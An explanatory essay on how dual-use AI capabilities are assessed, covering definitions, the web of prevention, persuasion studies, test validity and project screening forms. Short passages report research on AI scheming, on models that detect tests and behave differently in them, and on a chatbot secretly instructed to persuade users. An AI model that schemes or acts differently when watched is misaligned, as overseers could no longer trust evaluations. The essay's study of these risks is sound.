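# Assessing the dual-use capabilities of AI in complex socio-technical systems

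## What dual use means and where assessment takes place

Research or technology is dual-use if it can be used both for benefit and for serious harm. A current example is Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from the American company Anthropic with strong abilities in computer security. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence on these abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the same analysis of the code can help the program's maintainers repair the flaw before anyone exploits it, or help a thief or a hostile state exploit it first.

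Assessing a dual-use capability means finding out what the model can do, who could cause harm with it, how bad and how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it. Developers, universities, ethics committees, government institutes and outside testers share this work. Most of their vocabulary comes from arms export control and from biology, where scientists have argued for more than twenty years about experiments that could help somebody make a weapon. The two fields define "dual use" differently, which affects what an assessor looks for.

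### Two meanings of the term

In its older sense, "dual use" describes things with both civilian and military uses. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term to export control, where officials applied it to goods made for civilian customers that an army could also use. The European Union's 2021 export regulation still follows this meaning, covering items, including software, that have both civil and military uses, as well as items that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Hähnel considers this the most precise definition available but objects that it only determines which goods count and doesn't explain what they have in common.

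The newer meaning contrasts benefit with serious harm, whoever causes it. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* calls this the most common way to think about the subject today. Its best-known source is the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee described a "dual use" dilemma in biotechnology, in which the techniques that improve medicine and farming could also help terrorists. It named seven kinds of experiment that reviewers should examine beforehand, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or let it escape detection.

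This debate produced a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause significant harm. The standard definition comes from a June 2007 report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an American advisory body that grew out of one of the Fink committee's recommendations, according to *Summary, Dual-Use Issues Roundtable*, the record of an October 2007 meeting. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) wrongly credits it to the Fink Report. The board's definition covers research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel. The US National Institutes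 of Health later added national security to this list and raised the threshold to a "significant threat with broad potential consequences" (quoted in *The Limits of Dual Use*, *Issues in Science and Technology*). Neither version gives a number for how probable the result must be or how many people it must endanger, so two careful reviewers can judge the same project differently.

The civilian-military and benefit-harm meanings of dual use overlap but are not the same. In Hähnel's example, a pattern-recognition algorithm that identifies cancer cells could also identify military targets, which makes it dual use in the export-control sense. An army that schedules truck repairs with AI also puts a civilian product to military use, but that use is hardly dangerous. A civilian fraudster or terrorist, however, can do great damage without any military involvement. Lawmakers have not settled on one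 usage. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term "dual-use" to powerful general-purpose models because they might help with biological weapons or attacks on software. The EU's AI Act did not use the term for models, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* pointed out. The contrast between benefit and serious harm is more useful for assessing AI, since assessors worry at least as much about criminals and small groups as about armies.

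In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher of science John Forge (2009) instead ties dual use to weapons, and applies the term to knowledge, technologies and physical objects. An item whose main purpose is not weapons is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. A technique for spraying bacteria on gypsy moths qualifies because it would also produce an aerosol of anthrax. So does ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertiliser that bomb-makers buy and that Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate for that reason. Sarin does not qualify because it has no good use, though it still needs guarding for other reasons.

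Here, "risk" concerns how likely a group is to obtain the knowledge and turn it into a weapon design, while "threat" concerns whether a group exists that intends to do harm. Both change with time and place, and Forge accepts that an item's dual-use status changes with them. Scissors, for example, are dual use at the airport security screen but not at the baggage claim. Forge also makes a value judgment, counting all weapons innovation as bad, even by friendly states acting in self-defence, and admits to assuming this without argument.

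Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, in *Creative Uses of IT*, object that Forge's definition leaves out any technology that causes harm without being part of a weapon. This is a serious gap for AI, because the definition would exclude machine-written disinformation and automated fraud unless "weapon" were interpreted very broadly. Even computer attacks fit awkwardly. Riebe and colleagues note that the American legal definition of weapons of mass destruction covers poisons, disease organisms and radiation but not cyber weapons, although sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people. The dependence of Forge's definition on context is easier to keep than its restriction to weapons.

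### Why "could be used badly" is too wide

Under the loosest definition, a thing is dual use if somebody could do something bad with it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis test this definition on the kitchen knife. Kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. A definition that includes knives includes nearly everything, which is too much for anyone to review. Rappert and Selgelid (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, likewise concede that almost any scientific knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. The qualifier "of concern" is used to limit attention to cases where malevolent use could have catastrophic consequences.

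Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose drawing the line at a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. They compare this to the history of biological warfare. Before the First World War, armies occasionally poisoned a well or threw diseased corpses into a besieged city. Systematic research on anthrax, typhoid and botulinum toxin came later, and the prospect of harm on that larger scale led states to conclude a treaty. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps one person write one nasty letter is closer to the knife, but a system that lets one person write a million convincing and different letters may not be, even though each letter is no worse.

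The other test, directness, is harder to apply to AI. The DURC definition requires that others could *directly* misapply the results. A recipe for a more contagious virus meets that condition fairly well, but a language model mostly does not, because a person has to act on the text or code it produces before anyone gets hurt. Hähnel accordingly classes gene-editing tools such as CRISPR as goods that people can misuse directly, and large language models as goods whose harmful uses are indirect. Riebe and colleagues cite Lin's stronger argument that information technology should not count as dual use in the way physics, chemistry and biology do, because it is general-purpose and not harmful in itself.

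That argument is right that AI contributes to harm indirectly, but a model that removes the hardest step from an attack can matter a great deal even if five other steps remain. Because the contribution is indirect, the assessor has to know about those five steps as well as about the model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the biological framework can also work for AI, and have rewritten the board's seven categories of worrying research for generative AI.

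### Capability, behaviour, misuse and risk

People discussing a dangerous model can easily confuse its capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. A capability is what an AI system can be made to do under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does it. Suppose testers switch off a model's refusals, give it a place to run code and let it try two hundred times, and it breaks into a test computer once. The model has that capability under those conditions. Its behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, where it may decline the same request. Safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and account checks change the behaviour but can leave the capability unchanged.

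Misuse is a person's use of the system for a harmful purpose or, on some accounts, with blameworthy carelessness. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm in a given setting. A model with an alarming capability can pose little risk if nobody who wants to misuse it can get access, or if the target has already fixed the weakness. A modest capability can pose a larger risk if it reaches millions of people and the defences are poor. An assessor can therefore infer little about capability from a refusal in ordinary use, and needs more than a high score on a capability test to estimate risk.

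Philosophers disagree about which of these makes something dual use. Hähnel describes a determinist view, on which the potential for harm lies in the properties of the thing; an intentionalist view, on which almost anything becomes dangerous when someone intends to do harm with it; and a social contextualist view, which looks to the circumstances of use. Grinbaum and Adomaitis seem to take the determinist view, since they locate the potential for misuse in the model, whether or not its user knows it is there. Hähnel favours the contextualist view with elements of the other two. This seems the sensible choice for assessment. Assessors can learn about a model's properties by testing it, but to put a figure on risk they also need some account of who would misuse it and against whom.

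### The system around the model

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and other tools through which it has its effects. Suppose a criminal group wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, and has access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The model can analyse the code, but the group still needs other tools, such as software that lets the model run its own code and correct its mistakes, as well as a way into the hospital's network. It also needs members who can tell an attack that works from one that only looks plausible, and who know how to collect the money without getting caught.

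Other organisations also affect the outcome. The company that runs the model may notice the account and close it, unless the group has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines. The hospital may have already repaired the flaw, or it may depend on a ten-year-old program that nobody maintains. If it keeps good backups offline, it can recover over a weekend instead of having to cancel operations. Its own security staff may have used the same model before the attack to look for the same flaw. All these outcomes are possible with the same model, so a test of the model alone cannot distinguish between them.

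In a parallel case from biology, American scientists reported in 2002 that they had built live polio virus from strands of DNA bought by mail order. Rappert and Selgelid count this among the controversial experiments of the period. The number of people a deliberate release would hurt depends heavily on how many are vaccinated. Security agencies now talk about AI in similar terms. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agencies called for a response from whole organisations and from society as a whole, which means strengthening the model's surroundings as well as the model.

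### The dual-use pipeline and the web of prevention

Bioethicists describe the path from dual-use research to harm as a pipeline. Somebody has to conceive the research, carry it out and get a result with harmful potential. The result, or the technology built on it, then has to reach people who want to do harm, and they have to use it effectively. Writers on AI ethics have adopted the idea because it shows how many things must happen before anyone is harmed, and therefore how many chances there are to intervene.

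At the start of the pipeline, researchers choose what to work on, funders and companies choose what to pay for, and universities decide what to review. They can drop a project, change its design or train their staff to recognise a problem. The Fink committee wanted local biosafety committees to review worrying experiments at this point because scientists have often shared the substance of their work at conferences and with colleagues before they submit a paper. But a reviewer who reads only the plan may miss a danger that the scientists themselves don't foresee. Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile for pest control, but found that it killed even vaccinated mice. This raised the prospect of a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine.

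In the middle of the pipeline, assessment informs decisions about who gets the results. Scientists and journals decide what to publish, AI developers decide whether to release a model and to whom, and governments can restrict exports. In one such case, researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the NSABB recommended publishing the findings without the detailed methods. A World Health Organization meeting came to the opposite view in February 2012, the board reversed itself in March, and both papers appeared in full that June. Rappert and Selgelid report that the board changed its position partly because a misunderstanding was cleared up. Early public discussion had suggested that the airborne strains were as deadly as ordinary H5N1, but it emerged later that they did not kill the ferrets.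 The board had been weighing publication without reliable knowledge of how dangerous the strains were.

Access controls can also fail because someone else does the same work. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones, while watching for misuse. Before the largest version came out, two master's students at Brown University had published a replica. Others, who may have had no part in the original research, must therefore limit the damage at the end of the pipeline. Software makers repair flaws, hospitals keep backups, health services vaccinate, online platforms look for fake accounts, and the police pursue the people responsible.

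The "web of prevention" means measures of all these kinds working together. Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007), in *A Web of Prevention?*, trace the idea to Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. In 1993 Pearson argued that no arms-control treaty could be wholly effective and proposed a "web of deterrence" that would supplement treaties with export controls, protective measures and a firm international response. His doubt about treaties proved justified in 2001, when years of negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the ban on biological weapons collapsed. The International Committee of the Red Cross then put forward the web of prevention. Its *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity* (2003) lists the fields the web should connect, including disease surveillance, criminal law, industrial control and scientific codes of conduct. The proposal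 responded to a complaint that people in each field attended to their own part and seldom acted together.

The ICRC called the web the only effective approach, but this was an appeal, and nobody had compared the web with an alternative. The case for it is that each measure is insufficient alone, because plans do not reveal every result, publication rules do not bind rivals, and defences have gaps. The mix of measures also has to differ between fields. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, which compares three areas of technology, concludes that no single approach to governance can deal with the risks of all three. Because participants in the web share responsibility, each can easily assume that another has done the checking.

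Timing adds a further difficulty. Riebe and colleagues observe that harmful applications are easier to assess the more developed a technology is. Yet the chance to change course cheaply comes early, when assessors know least. The usual answer is to assess repeatedly and let each stage supply what the next one needs. For an AI system the work runs roughly in this order, although a late discovery can send the assessors back to an earlier stage:

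| Stage | Question | Who assesses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a project | Could others directly misapply the results? | Researchers, with their institution or funder | Decision to proceed, redesign or refer |
| Ethics review | Do the benefits justify the risks, and on what conditions? | Research ethics committee | Advice or approval, often with conditions |
| Testing the model | What can the system do when testers try hard to bring it out? | Developer, government institute or independent testers | Evidence of capability under stated conditions |
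| Trials with people | How much more do people achieve with the model than without it? | Researchers running controlled trials | Estimate of that improvement, known as uplift |
| Estimating harm | How likely and how severe is harm from a particular actor in a particular setting? | Risk analysts and specialists in the field concerned | Risk estimate with its assumptions |
| Deciding on release | What should become public, and who should get access? | Developer, authors and journals, sometimes governments | Terms of publication or access, and safeguards |
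| Reassessment | What has changed in the model, its users or the defences? | Developer, authorities and outside researchers | Revised estimate, and new restrictions or fewer |

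## Why dual-use capabilities are hard to assess

A general-purpose AI model has more uses than anyone can list, and its outputs often look the same whether a defender or an attacker asked for them. What people achieve with the model depends on tools, users and organisations that may be missing from a test. Users, attackers and defenders change their behaviour in response to the model and to each other. Intervening is also easiest before anyone knows much about the model's consequences. Each of these five difficulties limits what an assessor can conclude from a piece of evidence, but each has at least a partial remedy.

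### A list of uses that stays open

A reviewer can ask what a new pesticide is for and who will buy it, but a language model has no comparable purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis call such models a "generalist technology" because a single system can produce outputs for almost any setting, and they worry especially about misuses that current risk benchmarks do not cover. Hähnel thinks it is impossible to predict which theoretical knowledge somebody will use, when, and for what purpose. He classifies disruptive AI systems as "known unknowns", dual-use goods about which people realise they lack knowledge.

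Even if a model refuses every one of a thousand dangerous requests in a test, the tester can't tell what share of all dangerous requests it would refuse, because nobody can list them all. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system.

Benefits are also hard to count because most are small and go unrecorded, such as when a nurse drafts a leaflet faster or a programmer finds a bug sooner. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, identifies weighing benefits against risks as one of the difficulties in applying dual-use frameworks to AI. A reviewer has to compare millions of minor gains with a rare and severe loss, without a common unit for the two.

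In practice, assessors can ask a narrower question that doesn't require a complete list of uses, such as whether a model would help a particular kind of criminal break into a particular kind of network. This approach leaves other uses unexamined, so someone has to keep revising the list of scenarios, but it can still cover the harms that looked worst when the scenarios were chosen.

### Lin's objection

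In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Herbert Lin argues that physics, biology and information technology each lead to a great many applications, only some of which raise dual-use concerns. He treats the fields alike, although Riebe and colleagues read his objection as setting information technology apart from physics, biology and chemistry. Pencils and walkie-talkies, for example, are information technology, and criminals use both, but nobody proposes to control them. Lin adds that programming is a medium for expressing thoughts, much like writing, and finds it hard to imagine what governing such a medium would mean.

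Lin considers some software, such as cyber weapons, a dual-use technology of concern. Cyber weapons are programs designed to damage, disrupt or spy on computers. Their most important beneficial use is letting defenders test their own systems. Lin leaves open whether some areas of computing research help people create such weapons.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply that nothing in the definition of dual-use research of concern excludes information technology, since the definition depends only on what others could do with the results. Riebe and colleagues point to export controls. States have long restricted exports of encryption products, and in 2013 they added intrusion software to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement through which governments coordinate export controls. These cases partly support Lin, because officials controlled particular products rather than the whole field.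 But officials struggled to define intrusion software. Security companies complained that the wording could hamper their research, and the rules had to make exceptions for debuggers and other ordinary tools.

Lin is right about the level at which the dual-use label applies. Calling AI dual-use is about as informative as calling chemistry dual-use. A particular trained model, however, is a product whose abilities people can test, and some of those abilities, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, come close to Lin's own category of cyber weapons. It therefore makes sense to apply the label to the capabilities of a given system.

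Capabilities labelled dual-use are not all easy to control. In *Concluding Observations*, Harris recalls a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked weapons by how well efforts to stop their spread could work. It ranked nuclear weapons highest, cyber weapons lowest and biological weapons in between.

### Outputs that do not reveal intent

A phishing email that mentions a deadline and asks the recipient to click a link can be identical to an email from an honest colleague. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email is not given. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), and conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation presents a similar problem. They cite research in which true but misleading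 social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones. A propagandist could get an accurate news summary from a model that never writes falsehoods, then add the misleading context.

Computer intrusions are ambiguous in the same way. Lin distinguishes the means of getting into a system from the payload, the program that runs once the intruder is inside. Only the payload determines whether the intruder steals information or destroys it, so a victim who discovers the break-in usually cannot tell which to expect. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A government regards its own spying as beneficial and its rival's as harmful. By contrast, there is a well-established consensus that using a biological weapon is wrong.

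Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the user intends, and that models should refuse to produce it. Intent is also easier to infer from a longer record. An analyst reviewing an account can read hundreds of requests together and may be able to connect them with an actual attack. This is possible only where a company hosts the model and keeps records, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little to show how well such monitoring worked. Testers learn more by asking what an output would enable somebody to do than by asking whether it sounds malicious.

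### The tested model and the system in use

A model's measured ability can change without any change to the model. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Part of the model's persuasive power therefore came from people's belief that they were talking to an AI.

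*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, document retrieval, connections to other tools and users' working routines among the things that strongly shape a model's behaviour. It also notes that an outside supplier may update the model after the assessment, so that the organisation is no longer using the system that was approved.

This gap can undermine a claim that a model can't do something. Google DeepMind made such a claim about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers don't want. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument has to cover the deployed system, including its tools, its memory and the people supervising it. For example, a model might know little about its situation during a test but learn much more once deployed, from its instructions,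 web access and repeated exchanges.

### Persuasion in set-up conversations and in ordinary use

In those cases the surroundings add to what a model can do, but they can also remove most of its effect. Research on political persuasion provides unusually good evidence of this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Much of the advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached human experts could match it.

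Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation on a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when nobody arranges the conversation. The researchers built a chatbot service on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, and the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

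The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view whenever the subject could come up naturally, at most once per session. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

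| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift, in percentage points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and by about 0.82 with Claude. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and this distinction helps explain the gap.

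Many participants in the covert group never heard the intended argument. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among those who heard it, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The covert messages may have been too brief. The sentences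 that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A developer who had measured only the open conversation would have badly overestimated what a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions could achieve. The open conversation was longer, stayed on the subject and ended just before the researchers measured its effect, so the experiment cannot show which difference between the two treatments mattered most. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded, since in a side experiment by the same team, a shift in attitudes to social media fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks.

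The result also doesn't put a general limit on AI persuasion. The experiment covered one policy and used deliberately restrained instructions, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company could instead train a model to be more persuasive. A fraudster can write to the victim first instead of waiting for an opening, and a campaign may find people willing to have an open conversation. The confidence interval for the covert treatment also reaches nearly four points, enough to decide a close election. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. That is consistent with the experiment, but a successful covert campaign might leave little evidence for an outsider to find.

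### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cases like phishing to argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their case is strong for harms that require many steps. A would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the pathogen, and most of their questions along the way would be about ordinary biology. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the study of industrial disasters, goes further and dismisses safety claims about a component as "merely technical artifice" when those claims don't specify a context of use.

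Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to choose case by case. That claim is about where to intervene. Whether testing a model in isolation can help an assessor judge danger is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that it can. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, put seven models through the same persuasion experiments, with 19,145 participants. The models differed in how persuasive they were, with Anthropic's Claude models ahead of the rest. Since the setting was the same for all seven, the differences must come from the models.

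Model tests can therefore help to bound what is possible. One success is enough to establish a capability, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the testers' tools and effort, and a later user may have better tools. The effect of the open conversation about basic income is a reasonable upper limit for the effect of a few passing remarks by the same models, but not for that of ten such conversations or of a model specially trained in persuasion.

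The slogan is right about safety, but it doesn't mean that model tests are useless. Those who coined it want red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead it, because a developer has little to gain from discovering that its own product is an effective hacking tool. An assessor of dual-use capabilities needs both kinds of study that *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes: "upstream" study of a model's general dangers, and "downstream" study, the traditional engineering study of a system in its place of use.

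### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Even a careful test may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a sequence from a loose background concept to an exact definition, then a measuring instrument, and finally the measurements themselves. For example, a tester might start with the loose concept of "skill at cyber attacks", define it as the ability to take over a company network within a day without human help, then build twenty practice networks and count how many the model captures. If no security staff watch the practice networks, the count may be accurate but still poorly predict whether the model could take over a real company's network.

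Figures from actual use can mislead in the same way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose makers report crashes and "disengagements", when the automated system stops driving. Unless somebody has established how these counts relate to safety, a low count doesn't show that a car is safe. Counts of cyber attacks are also incomplete, because many attempts, both failed and successful, go unnoticed. Lin quotes an American nuclear security agency that recorded up to ten million significant "events" a day, of which fewer than one in ten thousand counted as successful attacks. An analyst could use either figure to describe the threat.

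A popular measure of AI progress depends on a similar assumption. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this works only if human working time predicts how hard a task is for AI. If a model handled some week-long tasks but failed many ten-minute ones, a single time horizon would describe it poorly.

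The best check would be to compare test scores with an accepted outside standard (criterion validity), but many dangerous capabilities have no such standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits this check for that reason. Persuasion is unusual because researchers could follow ordinary users for eight weeks and compare the results with test scores, whereas an equivalent experiment with a pathogen would be unethical.

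### Evaluation in layers

One response is to test at several levels and keep the results separate. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a three-layer scheme in which testers examine what a system can do, then what happens when people use it, and finally its effects on society. The middle layer needs its own data because, in the persuasion experiments, the top score in a staged conversation did not carry over to everyday use.

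The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried something similar in its ARIA programme. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three kinds of test: model testing to confirm the abilities that a developer claims, red teaming to try to provoke harm, and field testing to look for good and bad effects in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The test scenarios included "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner". Testers filled in questionnaires, and annotators labelled the dialogues.

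The pilot showed that evaluators can combine such different data, although NIST was still working on how to express the uncertainty in the combined scores. It tested for spoiled television plots, which are far less harmful than attacks on hospitals. For severe misuse, evaluators have to replace field testing with simulated networks, supervised trials with volunteers, records of past attacks or similar substitutes. ARIA also mostly doesn't cover the outermost layer, and NIST mentioned effects on the workforce only as a possible extension.

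### Users, attackers and defenders adapt

Assessment results also become outdated. Lin explains that a program that exploits a software flaw often works only once, because its use reveals the flaw and the victim repairs it. To do large and lasting damage, an attacker has to prepare different attacks for different systems and replace those that stop working. This limits what an assessor can infer from a model's success against last year's software. But these repairs also give attackers a reason to look for new flaws, and a model may make that search easier.

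Ordinary users also react to covert persuasion. In the basic income experiment, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company would run a greater risk of being found out and losing customers if it persuaded more forcefully. Researchers cannot detect this restraint on companies by studying one conversation in a laboratory.

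AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the report's finding that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it seems.

Forecasts remain useful despite adaptation, because some adaptation is slow. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have improved over a couple of decades, and they work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. An assessor can record which defences a conclusion relies on and when somebody last checked them. Early results can also help defenders act before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor report that computer security specialists, after long debate, generally prefer a world in which everyone has offensive tools to one in which only attackers do. That preference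 makes most sense where defenders can repair a flaw within days, and much less sense for a disease whose vaccine would take years to develop.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Technologies are easier to control early on, but their harms become clear only later. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know enough about a technology's harms to justify acting, they have come to depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge 1980, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

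Riebe and colleagues recount how the United States restricted trade in encryption products after the Second World War, when few besides armies needed them. The web then created large civilian demand, and in 1992 officials exempted mass-market products. When the government later proposed that copies of encryption keys be kept for the police, software developers and civil rights groups fought the plan and undermined the trade restrictions. Popular messaging services have since spread strong encryption around the world.

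Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to recommend decisions that people can reverse, rather than better prediction. Genus and Stirling list several parts of this advice, including keeping alternatives available, choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and continuing to monitor a technology after it is established. Collingridge called the expense of correcting a wrong decision its "control cost". By this standard, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is a safer first step than one that anybody can download, because the developer can restrict the hosted model the same day a problem is found, whereas nobody can recall downloaded copies. Even the hosted model becomes expensive to withdraw once hospitals and software firms have built their work around it.

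Genus and Stirling also report that some scholars think Collingridge separated technology from society too neatly and overlooked chances to influence a design while engineers are still working on it. He also wanted affected people to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence. His warning about experts has held up better. He thought that experts who advise large organisations and governments tend to be too optimistic and to serve whoever commissioned them, which is an argument against relying on developers' assessments of their own models.

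The dilemma is somewhat milder for AI than in Collingridge's version, because a developer can test a finished model before anyone depends on it. At that point the developer can still easily withhold the model and already knows a good deal about its capabilities, but the uses people will find for it are largely unknown. Brenneis argues that because AI is so difficult to govern later, researchers should consider misuse from the start, using checklists, pre-registration and ethics committees. Such early reviews are easy to act on, but the reviewers have to judge a project before there is a model to test.

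## Screening a research project before it starts

Screening is a short first check in which a research team decides whether its project needs a fuller review. The team usually fills in a form before it has any results, then goes ahead, changes the plan or refers the project to an ethics committee. It can err by referring a harmless project or by going ahead with one whose danger nobody noticed. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm, and that too much lets fear hold research back. The essay advises stronger oversight for greater risks, which is sensible, but the team must still work out how great its own risks are. Four published instruments can help with this, and they differ a good deal in what the team has to consider.

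### Purpose, funding and secrecy

In Germany, 76 universities have adopted a "civil clause", a voluntary commitment to stay out of military research. Many stop at a declaration, but the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) agreed on a procedure in 2014. Riebe and colleagues, who work there, reproduce the questionnaire. In substance, its eight questions are:

1. Is this basic research?
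2. Does it have a peaceful intent?
3. Does the project serve a civilian purpose?
4. If an applied project does or might serve a military purpose, does it go beyond improving protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence?
5. Does the project's design give these applications a peaceful intent?
6. Is the funder a military organisation, close to one, or a company that sells to the military?
7. Could the team become financially or structurally dependent on that funder?
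8. Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication?

If the project seems to be of concern, the ethics committee makes a recommendation to the university's administration.

Several of these questions have factual answers that a researcher knows on the first day, such as who is paying and what the contract says about publication, so the form is quick to complete and fairly hard to fudge. But it covers dual use only in the civilian and military sense. A team with peaceful intentions, a civilian funder and freedom to publish passes easily, however useful its results would be to a fraudster or a terrorist. On the last question, Darmstadt treats a restriction on publication as a warning sign, whereas in biology the NSABB once recommended such a restriction for the bird flu papers.

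Riebe and colleagues concede that civilian and military work are hard to separate because knowledge and products spill over between them. They see the questionnaire mainly as a way to start a discussion and make researchers more aware of the risks. The university doesn't intend it to name and shame anyone, which matters because researchers who expect to be accused have a reason to give bland answers.

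### Misuse by other people

A second German form starts from what outsiders could do with the results. The German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, run a joint committee on security-relevant research, which drew partly on the Darmstadt form for its *Key questions for the ethical assessment of security-relevant research*. The 2020 version begins with three questions for the researchers: whether the project is likely to be security-relevant, whether cooperation partners could cause security-related risks, and whether the project conflicts with the law. The answers indicate whether the team should consult a committee for ethics in security-relevant research (KEF).

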